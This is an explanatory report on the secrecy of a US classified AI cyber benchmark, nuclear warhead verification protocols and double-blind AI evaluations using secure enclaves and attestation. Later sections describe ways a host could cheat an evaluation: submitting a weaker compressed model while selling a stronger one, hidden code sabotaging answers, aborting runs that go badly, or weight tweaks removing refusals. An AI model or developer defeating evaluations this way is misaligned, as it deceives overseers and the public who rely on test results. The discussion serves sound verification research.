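The case for secrecy hardly applies to the framework itself. A foreign hacker would learn little from the rules on who may enter the room where a model is stored or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology. Forlini notes that it's unclear whether the White House was protecting national security or didn't want comments from outside experts.

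### Who checks the benchmark

Secret tests can give wrong results, as any test can. Suppose the benchmark has 100 independent tasks and a model is covered if it completes at least 50. A model with a true success rate of 45% would reach that threshold by chance about 18% of the time. With 400 tasks and the same 50% threshold, that falls to about 2.5%. The NSA hasn't published how many tasks it uses or how it handles borderline results, so a developer can't tell whether its model is clearly over the threshold or reached it by chance.

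In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch errors. The officials the Director must consult offer some check, but they work for the same administration and most have no testing staff of their own.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university institutions that work mainly for the government, as third-party assessors. Her examples are centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision,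 a division of work similar to the one the government already uses to approve cloud services.

The proposal would answer much of the criticism without publishing any tasks. It would make the test independent of AI companies, though not as independent of the NSA. Liu counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre that depends on Defense Department funding may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its benchmark is wrong. Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would also take time, and there are only 30 days. Checking the benchmark once, before the NSA uses it, would be easier for the centres than checking every result. The NSA could separately use cryptographic methods, explained in a later section, to prove that it had finalised the test in advance.

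Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which seems easier to grant. A hospital or bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool, and a competitor that doesn't get it will want to know why it was excluded.

Hickok's objections concern democratic control more than technical error. The order doesn't require any unclassified report to Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She says journalists and researchers can't obtain the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. Even a company's developers may not learn how their model scored if they lack clearances. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where officials publish criteria and keep records that a court can review.

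The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a developer, unlike a drug manufacturer, can release its product without government approval. But the difference is smaller if companies feel unable to refuse the NSA. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objects that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies know what's in it. Nolan quotes both, along with Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian agency oversee frontier models.

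### The halt to CAISI's reports

The government already had a civilian agency, CAISI, that tested models and published some of the results. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The article, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models internally. White House officials also had it remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

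The same people described a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in evaluations, and some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers. The company had a reason to prefer CAISI, because security officials might be more likely to call a model risky and slow its release.

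Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration on 26 June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) supports the NSA's involvement and argues that it should work with CAISI. Budd's main example is CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026. They include research on security flaws, which could help American businesses avoid unsafe systems.

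This example supports his case well. DeepSeek's models are open, so a report on them needn't reveal an American company's secrets, and CAISI can use unclassified tests. The order doesn't require such reports to stop. The halt makes more sense for reports on unreleased American models or for tests that resemble the NSA's, where a published score might help someone infer the threshold. A rule that covered only those would have protected the benchmark while withholding much less information from the public.

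The choice of agency also affects the quality of the tests. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of large technology companies (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). The NSA has more expertise in attacks and far more secrets to test with. But when CAISI publishes a method, outside researchers can find its errors for free, which they can't do for a classified benchmark.

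### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Also in June 2026, the government used export controls rather than the framework to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The restrictions also cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5. Forlini reports that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

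The agencies had until August to complete the benchmark and the framework, so the government was probably not applying a finished version of either. It didn't need them, because the Commerce Department administers export controls under separate laws. Trump's promise that section 3 creates no licensing power therefore gave Anthropic no protection. Other developers that decline a voluntary test must now consider whether the government could restrict their models anyway, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the episode affects companies' compliance.

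The episode, which Defense One describes as a dispute between Anthropic and the administration, also shows why it matters whether a company can contest a finding. In a future dispute, the government might rely on the classified benchmark to argue that a model is too dangerous to export. The company could present its own test results, but it might not know which tasks its model had completed, how many attempts the NSA had allowed or whether the testers had switched off its safeguards, any of which could change the result. A court could examine the evidence in private, but judges would still need an expert independent of the NSA.

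Hickok argues that few foreign businesses will want to depend on AI models that someone can unplug "overnight", and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. The NSA spies on foreign governments, so they would find it hard to accept even an honest certificate from it without seeing the test.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about recent discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. American AI companies had told the government about the discoveries. According to The Paypers (2026), the agencies had assessed them with the companies but didn't name the affected systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agencies' conclusion that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread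 threat".

The agencies attributed the discoveries to disclosures by the companies, and as far as public accounts show, the classified benchmark did not produce them. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that some encryption depends on, and had published it a few days earlier. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

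It's unclear whether Anthropic's published method was among the discoveries the agencies meant. At least some of the information was still secret. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" important and couldn't yet give all the details. Withholding them makes sense because an attacker could use a new method immediately, while organisations may need years to replace their encryption. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

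Outsiders had to act on the warning without seeing the evidence for it. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publicly supported the advice. But Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* and CBS News together explain that Anthropic's method was aimed at structured lattices, a type of mathematics that some post-quantum encryption uses. The advice can still be right, because a theoretical weakness in the new encryption may be much less serious than the known weakness of the old. A bank's engineers would have to take the agencies' word that this is still true given the unpublished discoveries.

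A benchmark would have trouble finding such discoveries, because the NSA can only write an answer key for attacks it already knows. The NSA could ask a model to attack a cipher it believes is secure, but a success would be as new to the NSA as to the company. If the NSA tested a model on a cipher it had secretly learned to break, the choice of cipher might reveal that it could break it. The companies' researchers could explore more freely, using models that the government may not have had, and Executive Order 14409 does not require them to report what they find.

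## How nuclear inspectors have checked warheads without learning their design

Outsiders have to trust the NSA that its secret benchmark measures what it should. Countries negotiating over nuclear weapons rarely rely on each other's assurances, and physicists have worked for decades on ways to check a warhead without seeing its design. The US government ran a field test on the problem in 1967.

Arms treaties have mostly avoided checking warheads themselves. US and Russian inspectors counted missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to identify. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* that this doesn't work for warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement. There the inspector sees only a closed container that the host says holds a warhead. The host could put a dummy inside,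 dismantle it, keep the real weapon and claim credit for a reduction.

Opening the container would answer the question but reveal the design. Most useful measurements would also reveal part of it, because the radiation that a warhead emits or blocks depends on its materials and their shape. If the inspector comes from a country without nuclear weapons, the host must also comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear states from helping others build a bomb.

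A fake can also closely resemble a real warhead. The 2023 paper *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* distinguishes fakes in which the host has replaced some of the material from fakes with the right materials in the wrong arrangement, and a reliable test has to catch both.

### The information barrier

The traditional solution is an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. A radiation detector measures the object in detail, and a computer inside the device compares the hidden measurement with criteria that both sides agreed on beforehand. The device then shows a green light if the object meets the criteria or a red light if it doesn't.

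The device can check an object for attributes, which are unclassified properties such as containing at least a certain mass of plutonium. It can instead compare the object with a template, the detailed radiation signature of a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

| | Attributes | Template |
|---|---|---|
| What a green light means | The object has the agreed properties | The object closely matches the reference warhead |
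| What the two sides need first | A list of properties and thresholds | A reference warhead that both accept |
| Main weakness | The host knows exactly which fakes would pass | The fingerprint is itself highly classified |

If the agreed minimum were 500 grams of plutonium, a host could put 500 grams in a can and keep the rest. A template is much harder to fool and can also distinguish one type of warhead from another.

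The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, chose to measure attributes in their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. According to Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the measurements confirmed only that plutonium was present, that there was at least a minimum mass of it, and that its mix of isotopes (different forms of the element) was within agreed limits. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, so the measurements couldn't show that an object was a complete warhead. They were enough for the Initiative's purpose, which was to let the IAEA monitor material that the two countries had declared surplus. The project ended without either country putting the system into regular use.

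### The UK–Norway exercises

Britain and Norway tested the whole inspection procedure as well as the device. Hoibraten (2011) describes their project as the first in which a nuclear and a non-nuclear state worked together on verifying warhead dismantlement. They swapped roles for the exercises, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and Britain an inspector from a non-nuclear state. Mistakes were much less dangerous this way because Norway had no warhead design to give away.

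In December 2008 the British team visited mock-up facilities in Norway and negotiated what inspectors would be allowed to see. In June 2009 it returned to follow the dismantlement of an imaginary warhead. During this second visit, the two countries field-tested their information barrier for the first time, using two prototypes they had designed together (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

Much of the exercise concerned managed access, which means admitting inspectors to a secret site under restrictions, such as escorts and covers over sensitive equipment. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009) reported that the first visit was intrusive and took a lot of resources. Managed access also couldn't solve the problem of initialisation, which is how the inspector knows that the object entering the process is a warhead.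 Escorts and seals can show that nobody has swapped the object since the inspector first saw it, but the inspector also needs a measurement to tell whether it was a warhead or a dummy at that point.

The two countries continued the work after 2010 and added research on what makes inspectors confident in a result. An inspector who sees only a green light has to judge the host as well as the light. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* describes simulated inspections that King's College London ran with participants from six countries, including Russia and Egypt, to study trust between people who can't have full information.

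Britain has also run warhead dismantlement exercises with the United States. The US Department of Energy (2017) explains that a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange classified weapons information, so they can study sensitive problems in depth. They can presumably check together whether a procedure leaks secrets, which rivals can't do because the check would reveal those secrets.

### Who supplies the device

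Each side has to examine an information barrier before relying on it. The host checks that the device won't leak anything, which is called certification. The inspector checks that it works as designed and displays real measurements, which is called authentication.

These checks conflict because whichever side handles the device last could tamper with it. The host may worry that the inspector has added a hidden recorder, and the inspector may worry that the host has added a hidden switch that will turn the light green. Once the device has measured a warhead, it may contain secrets, so the host can't let the inspector take it apart to look for the switch.

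Most projects have assumed that the host would supply the device. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, argue that this makes certification fairly simple but authentication extremely difficult, because the inspector has to examine the device on the host's premises and perhaps with the host's tools.

Joint design, as in the UK–Norway project, lets both sides understand what the device is supposed to do, but it doesn't prove that the device used in an inspection matches the design. Simple hardware makes the match easier to check, because a device with few parts and little software has fewer places to hide something.

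Inspectors can also use random choice to guard against a rigged measuring device. Suppose the host builds ten identical copies of the device, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine home. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspector can find the tampering in any of the nine. If the host has rigged only one, there's a 90% chance that the inspector takes it home instead of using it for the measurement. This works only if the inspector's laboratory can recognise tampering and the host can't swap the chosen copy afterwards.

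Philippe, Barak and Glaser propose that the inspector supply a single-use device. The host runs it inside a box that blocks radio signals and records the result in a form neither side can later change, but does not yet show it to the inspector. The host then keeps the device and can take it apart or even destroy it to look for hidden functions. If the host finds none, it releases the result.

A dishonest inspector could still program the device to give a false pass or fail that answers a different question about the warhead. One answer would reveal little, but 20 inspections could reveal 20 bits of information. The host examines the device to look for such a program before releasing any results. If the host refuses to release a result, it protects its secrets, but the inspector doesn't learn whether the object was a fake.

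### A measurement with nothing to hide

The Princeton physicist Glaser, with the computer scientist Barak and the physicist Goldston, proposed avoiding the secret measurement altogether. They published the idea in *Nature* in 2014, after several earlier papers. They adapted it from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which let one person prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

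Their 2012 paper explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting equal numbers of marbles in the two buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice, so he can be fairly confident that the tenth is equal too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly matched, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

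For warheads, the researchers replaced the buckets with bubble detectors, which are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of liquid. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a detector can add up the neutrons from several exposures without any electronics. The inspection then works as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a total count, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
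2. The inspector chooses the angles and detector positions to measure.
3. The host privately exposes each detector to some neutrons in advance. This preload is the agreed total minus the count expected behind a genuine warhead.
4. The inspector randomly decides which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the item under test.
5. The host exposes both objects to the neutrons while both sides monitor the source. They then count the bubbles.

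Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles per detector, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 2,000 at one position. The host preloads that detector with 3,000. At another position the warhead might let through only enough for 800, so the host preloads 4,200. Every detector in the array finishes at about 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image that they could have predicted without doing the inspection.

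The counts vary because neutrons arrive at random. They follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean. For a mean of 5,000 bubbles, the standard deviation is about 71, or 1.4%, so around 95% of counts should fall between 4,860 and 5,140. If a fake let through enough neutrons for 2,300 bubbles at the first position, the detector would finish at about 5,300, more than four standard deviations above the mean.

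A smaller difference could go unnoticed at one detector but still show up across many. An excess of 50 is well within one detector's random variation. But if 100 detectors each had an expected excess of 50, the total would be 5,000 too high, while its random variation would be only about 707.

The preload also has to be random. If the host put exactly 3,000 bubbles in the first detector every time, only the other 2,000 would vary, and the standard deviation of the combined count would be about 45 instead of 71. An inspector who saw enough repeated measurements could infer the secret 2,000 from this. The host prevents the leak by making the preload with neutrons too, so that the combined count varies just as it would with no warhead present.

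In computer simulations, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings in a non-nuclear test object with lead rings of the same size. They used a total count of 1,000 and set each test to wrongly reject 5% of genuine items. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best of the simple tests missed fewer than 1% of the fakes. But this substitution was large and simple. The neutrons they used cause fission in uranium-235 and uranium-238 at similar rates, so detecting a swap between the two might require neutrons of another energy.

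This method removes much of the conflict between the host's check and the inspector's. After a successful test, the bubble counts contain no secret, so the inspector can examine the detectors. But if the inspector could tell the preloaded bubbles from those formed during the test, perhaps by their age, the design would leak.

### Why the host can't prepare for a fake

A dishonest host could preload a set of detectors to match a fake warhead, so that the fake also produced a uniform image. To guard against this, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host needs the genuine preload behind the reference and the false preload behind the fake. A random choice gives this pairing only half the time, and otherwise neither image is uniform.

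If the inspector repeats the test with fresh preloads and makes a new random choice each time, the host's luck soon runs out:

| Rounds | Chance that a cheating host passes them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Testing many warheads at once is faster. In an example from Philippe and colleagues, the host prepares 26 preloads for 25 items and one reference. If one item is a fake, its special preload has only a 1-in-26 chance of ending up behind it, so the inspector catches the host about 96% of the time in a single round.

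These figures assume that every mismatch shows up. Real measurements are noisy, and Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, include this in their calculation. Let *n* be the number of objects, including the reference, and *β* the highest chance that a mismatch passes unnoticed. The host's chance of escaping in one round is then at most

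1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

For ten objects and *β* = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. A second independent round reduces it to under 4%.

The host has the same one-in-ten chance of avoiding detection with nine fakes as with one, because with nine it needs only the one genuine preload to land behind the reference. With five fakes, there are 252 ways to divide the preloads between real and false objects, and only one of them lets the host avoid detection. An inspector who passes all ten objects could therefore have been fooled about nine of them, so a second round is well worth the time.

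Cheating also carries a risk for the host, because the method guarantees secrecy only if the host follows the rules. A mismatch produces a non-uniform image, and the pattern can reveal something about the real warhead as well as the fake.

### The 2016 experiment

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using small cubes of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead. They arranged the cubes under an aluminium hood, fired neutrons at them and recorded the result on a row of seven bubble detectors. The detectors already carried the preload for a reference arrangement of the cubes.

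The researchers tested an identical arrangement and four fakes. They exposed each one ten times, for about four minutes each time, and added the counts to reach an agreed total of 1,191.

| Object under the hood | Chance of so large a deviation from a genuine object |
|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the reference | 47% |
| Arrangement swapped from left to right | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
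| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The first three fakes were obvious. The last was less clear, and an inspector who rejected objects only when the chance was below 1% would have accepted it. The researchers recommend a stricter test or repeated measurements for such cases. A stricter test catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine warheads. After a rejection, the inspector and host would argue about whether the host had cheated or a genuine warhead had failed by chance.

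The experiment also shows how the noise can leak information before the method is perfected. Ideally, the variance of each count would equal the total, 1,191. Philippe and colleagues predicted an average variance of 2,964 because they had a limited number of calibration and reference measurements. Their formula for the variance is twice the total plus the count behind the reference object, so the prediction implies that about 582 of the 1,191 passed through the reference. They note that the host can remove this leak by measuring the reference more thoroughly beforehand.

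The researchers used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy. They tested whether the detectors can tell objects apart, while the benefit of the inspector's random choice follows from the mathematics. Princeton University (2016) listed other open questions, including how to obtain and confirm a real warhead as the reference, how to keep the preloads secret and trustworthy, and how to fire neutrons safely at an actual weapon.

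### Objections from the weapons laboratories

A panel at Sandia had already raised some of these questions in September 2014. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the panel's main objection, which is that the method proves only that objects are the same. If every container is empty, every test passes. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead known to be real, and it must be available under secure custody at every later inspection.

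Glaser and his co-authors suggest taking the reference warhead from a deployed missile, since a country presumably wouldn't rely on dummies for its defence. An inspector might still suspect that the host had planted one. The Sandia panel suggests choosing several warheads at random from a large missile field and checking that they match. To cheat, the host would have to have planted dummies throughout the field.

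The panel also worried about accidents. If the object were slightly out of position, its edges would appear in the image. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the entire preload, which is as secret as the warhead. Tiny misalignments over many inspections could together leak information. The inspector would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, to confirm that it worked, but any rejection could reveal part of the design.

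Shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles would hide where each one had been. The inspector could still see that some counts were wrong, but not the shape they formed. The host could also check the results before releasing them. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests first photographing the detectors without developing the film. If the host then finds no secret in the detectors, the inspector can compare them with the photographs to make sure the host hasn't altered them. But as with the one-use device, a host that is allowed to withhold bad results can hide cheating as well as accidents.

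Time is another constraint. The panel estimated that each measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and thought that many more than tens per object would be impractical. A cryptographic protocol, by contrast, can run thousands of rounds in the time it takes to prepare one set of detectors.

Despite these objections, the panel thought that the inspector's last-minute choice could be valuable with almost any detector, including one the host owns. It gives the inspector some control over the test without access to the secret data. This is probably the easiest part of the proposal to use elsewhere.

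### Later methods

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT (2016) proposed a different way to hide the measurement, by protecting the data physically instead of relying on electronics or software. In a later version, the host puts a second hidden object, called an encrypting filter, in the neutron beam. The inspector measures the reference and the tested item behind the same filter. If the signals match, the objects match, but the inspector can't tell how much of either signal comes from the filter. Jake Hecla, who later wrote OpenAI's unclassified nuclear questions, helped develop this version.

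In 2018, *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* reported simulations in which a measurement could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* followed in 2019 with an experiment. It used neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb strongly, so it could detect changes in both material and shape. The method still leaks a little information, because the inspector could estimate the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter, which sets an upper limit for the object alone. The researchers argue that a filter containing one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make this limit too high to be useful.

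*Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography* proposes replacing the preloaded detectors with a printed complement of the expected image. A half-silvered mirror would combine the print with the live image, and a camera would record the sum. This method would be much faster than counting bubbles, but the camera would bring back some of the electronics that Glaser and his co-authors wanted to avoid.

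None of these experiments used a real warhead. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference* still concluded that nobody had fully worked out an optimal protocol.

### What is different about an AI model

In a warhead inspection, only the host has a secret to protect. Both sides know the angles, the neutron energies and the statistical test, so the host can study the procedure in advance and confirm that it collects no more information than agreed. NNSA couldn't let Anthropic check its test this way, because the agency's questions were also secret. An information barrier for AI would have to hide the questions from the host as well as the model from the inspector. The next section explains cryptographic methods for proving facts about secret computations.

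A model is also much easier to copy than a warhead, so inspectors can't use seals and guards to show that the tested version is the one on sale. But two copies of a model can be identical to the last digit, so proving that they match is far easier than it is for two warheads of the same type, where inspectors have to allow for small manufacturing differences and noise.

Proving a match is less useful for AI models, however, because there is no agreed reference model. A warhead from a deployed missile is a believable example of a real weapon, but no existing model is similarly accepted as an example of a safe one, and companies release new models because they can do things the old ones couldn't. AI testers therefore have to measure what a model can do, which is closer to checking attributes and has the same weakness if the host knows the threshold.

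## Testing a secret model with secret questions

In an ideal test of a secret model, the host supplies the weights, the inspector supplies the questions and a way of marking the answers, and both learn only a result whose form they agreed on beforehand. Cryptographers have long studied a simple version of this problem, called the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They could each tell a mutual friend, who would announce the answer and forget the amounts. If they have no such friend, they need a machine or a mathematical procedure to do this.

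Until recently, one side in every outside test of a private AI model had to trust the other with its secrets, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, software that lets organisations run calculations on each other's data without seeing it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a trial of PySyft at Google and say they know of no outside tester that has received a readable copy of frontier weights to keep its questions secret. NNSA may be an exception, if its staff could read Claude's weights.

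The trial used a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a protected part of a chip meant to hide data even from the computer's owner. The host and inspector both send their secrets into the enclave, and only the agreed result comes out.

### Fixing the model and the questions

Before the test, each side publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that ties it to a particular file without revealing the contents. A standard program called a hash function makes the fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

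The commitments stop the host from substituting a weaker model after learning something about the questions, and stop the inspector from replacing the questions after seeing a result it didn't like.

A fingerprint alone doesn't hide a file that someone can guess. If the inspector committed to a list of short answers, the host could compute the fingerprint of every plausible list and look for a match. The inspector therefore adds a long random string *r* to the file and publishes

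*c* = *H*(*r*, file)

where *H* is the hash function. The inspector reveals *r* only inside the enclave. Nobody can guess billions of weights, so the host can leave out the random string. Its plain fingerprint then lets others recognise the same model later.

The NSA could use a commitment to show that it had finalised its cyber benchmark in advance. It would publish a single fingerprint of the tasks, the scoring method and the threshold. If a company later disputed a result, a cleared assessor or a judge could check the NSA's files against the fingerprint. This would prove that the agency hadn't changed the threshold after seeing the company's model, but not that the threshold was a good one.

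### Inspecting the code

Both sides next examine the programs that will handle their secrets. A cheating host could hide an instruction that copies the questions into a log, and a cheating inspector could write a marking program that outputs pieces of the weights instead of a score. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the enclave runs a program only after both sides have approved it. The two sides can write and test their programs beforehand on a mock model and mock questions.

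The programs may be secret too. A company's code for running its model can reveal how the model works, and an inspector's code for marking the answers can reveal what the inspector is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list. Adding two arrays of numbers would be on the list, for example, because it can't send data anywhere. The inspector then knows that the company's hidden code can't transmit the questions, even without knowing what that code does.

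The approved list does more to prevent leaks than to keep the test honest. Hidden code that can't send anything out could still make the model answer badly, so an inspector who accepts such code is relying on the host not to have sabotaged the test.

The design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds two precautions. The model and the marking code run in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the enclave, so that malicious code in either can't tamper with the rest of the system. When customers later use the model, each session starts with empty memory, so that nothing remains from the one before.

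### What the chip signs

Approving the code only helps if the machine then runs that code, so the enclave takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, from the start-up code to the test program. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key, producing a statement called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates showing which keys belong to genuine chips.

Each side compares the attestation with the fingerprints it expects. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild the software and compute the fingerprints. One honest person who finds a mismatch and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

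A cheating host or inspector could present an old attestation from an earlier, honest run. To prevent this, each side sends a fresh random number that the new attestation must include. A cheater could also show a real attestation from one machine while receiving the secrets on another. The enclave therefore creates a new encryption key when it starts and puts the public half in the attestation. Only that enclave can read what the host and inspector encrypt with it. A cheater could also run old chip firmware with known flaws, so both sides should refuse versions below an agreed minimum.

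The host and inspector send in the encrypted weights and questions only after these checks. Whoever started the enclave has no extra power except to switch it off, but a cheat could use that power to stop a test that seemed to be going badly and blame a technical fault. The two sides could agree to count every run that starts, including those that don't finish.

Only the chip manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers of its software, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues describe the protection as close to trustless, because the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break it.

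### Matching the tested model to the one on sale

The enclave's final attestation links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the marking code. Schnabl and colleagues publish this attestation in a permanent public log. In their design, customers also use the model inside an enclave, which starts only if the weights match a logged fingerprint. Each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the audited model and its score.

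This would have shown whether NNSA tested the same Claude that the public used. It works only if the company runs its public service in enclaves. Otherwise, a cheating host could publish the fingerprint of one file and serve customers from another.

An exact match is also a strict requirement, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and this changes the fingerprint completely. Schnabl and colleagues get around the problem by compressing the model inside an enclave, which attests that the small version came from the large one. But this doesn't show that the two behave alike. In their experiment, a compressed version of Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 51.4% on a benchmark of general knowledge, while a less compressed version scored 58.9%. Part of the gap arose because the two versions could take in different amounts of text at once. A host that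 expected the test to find problems would prefer to submit the weaker version and sell the stronger one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a signed record of changes, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect, such as removing a model's refusals. The fingerprint should also cover the hidden instructions, filters and tools that come with the model.

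### The trials so far

OpenMined first tried this kind of test in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* explains that Anthropic substituted GPT-2, an openly available model that OpenAI released in 2019, for its own model. The institute tested it on five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions. The software ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI. Neither side was protecting a real secret, so the trial mainly showed which features were still missing.

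The first trial with real secrets came in August 2026. Google DeepMind put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in an enclave on a single H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts that no model had processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

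*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google, OpenMined and AVERI, don't report the model's scores or the number of prompts. The trial is evidence that the organisations could agree on such a test and run it, but without those figures outsiders can't judge how well it measured anything.

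The paper describes where the trial fell short of the full procedure. AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against an approved list, because Google would have needed to do a great deal of engineering to run Gemini using only operations from public software libraries. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, although its source code was public. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

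Google was therefore the host, the owner of the computers and part of the system used to verify them. AVERI had much better protection than a tester who types questions into a company's website, but it still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. The result would have been more convincing if the test had used a rival company's cloud and an independent attestation service.

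Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now the slowest part, rather than the computing. They put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chip, and didn't measure it in the trial.

Schnabl and colleagues did measure speed, but on less suitable hardware. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors at Amazon Web Services and produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, against 202 for a similar model on a modern AI chip without an enclave. At these speeds, 100 answers of 500 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave and about four minutes on the AI chip.

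| Set-up | Speed, tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| The same number of processors without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| AI chip without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

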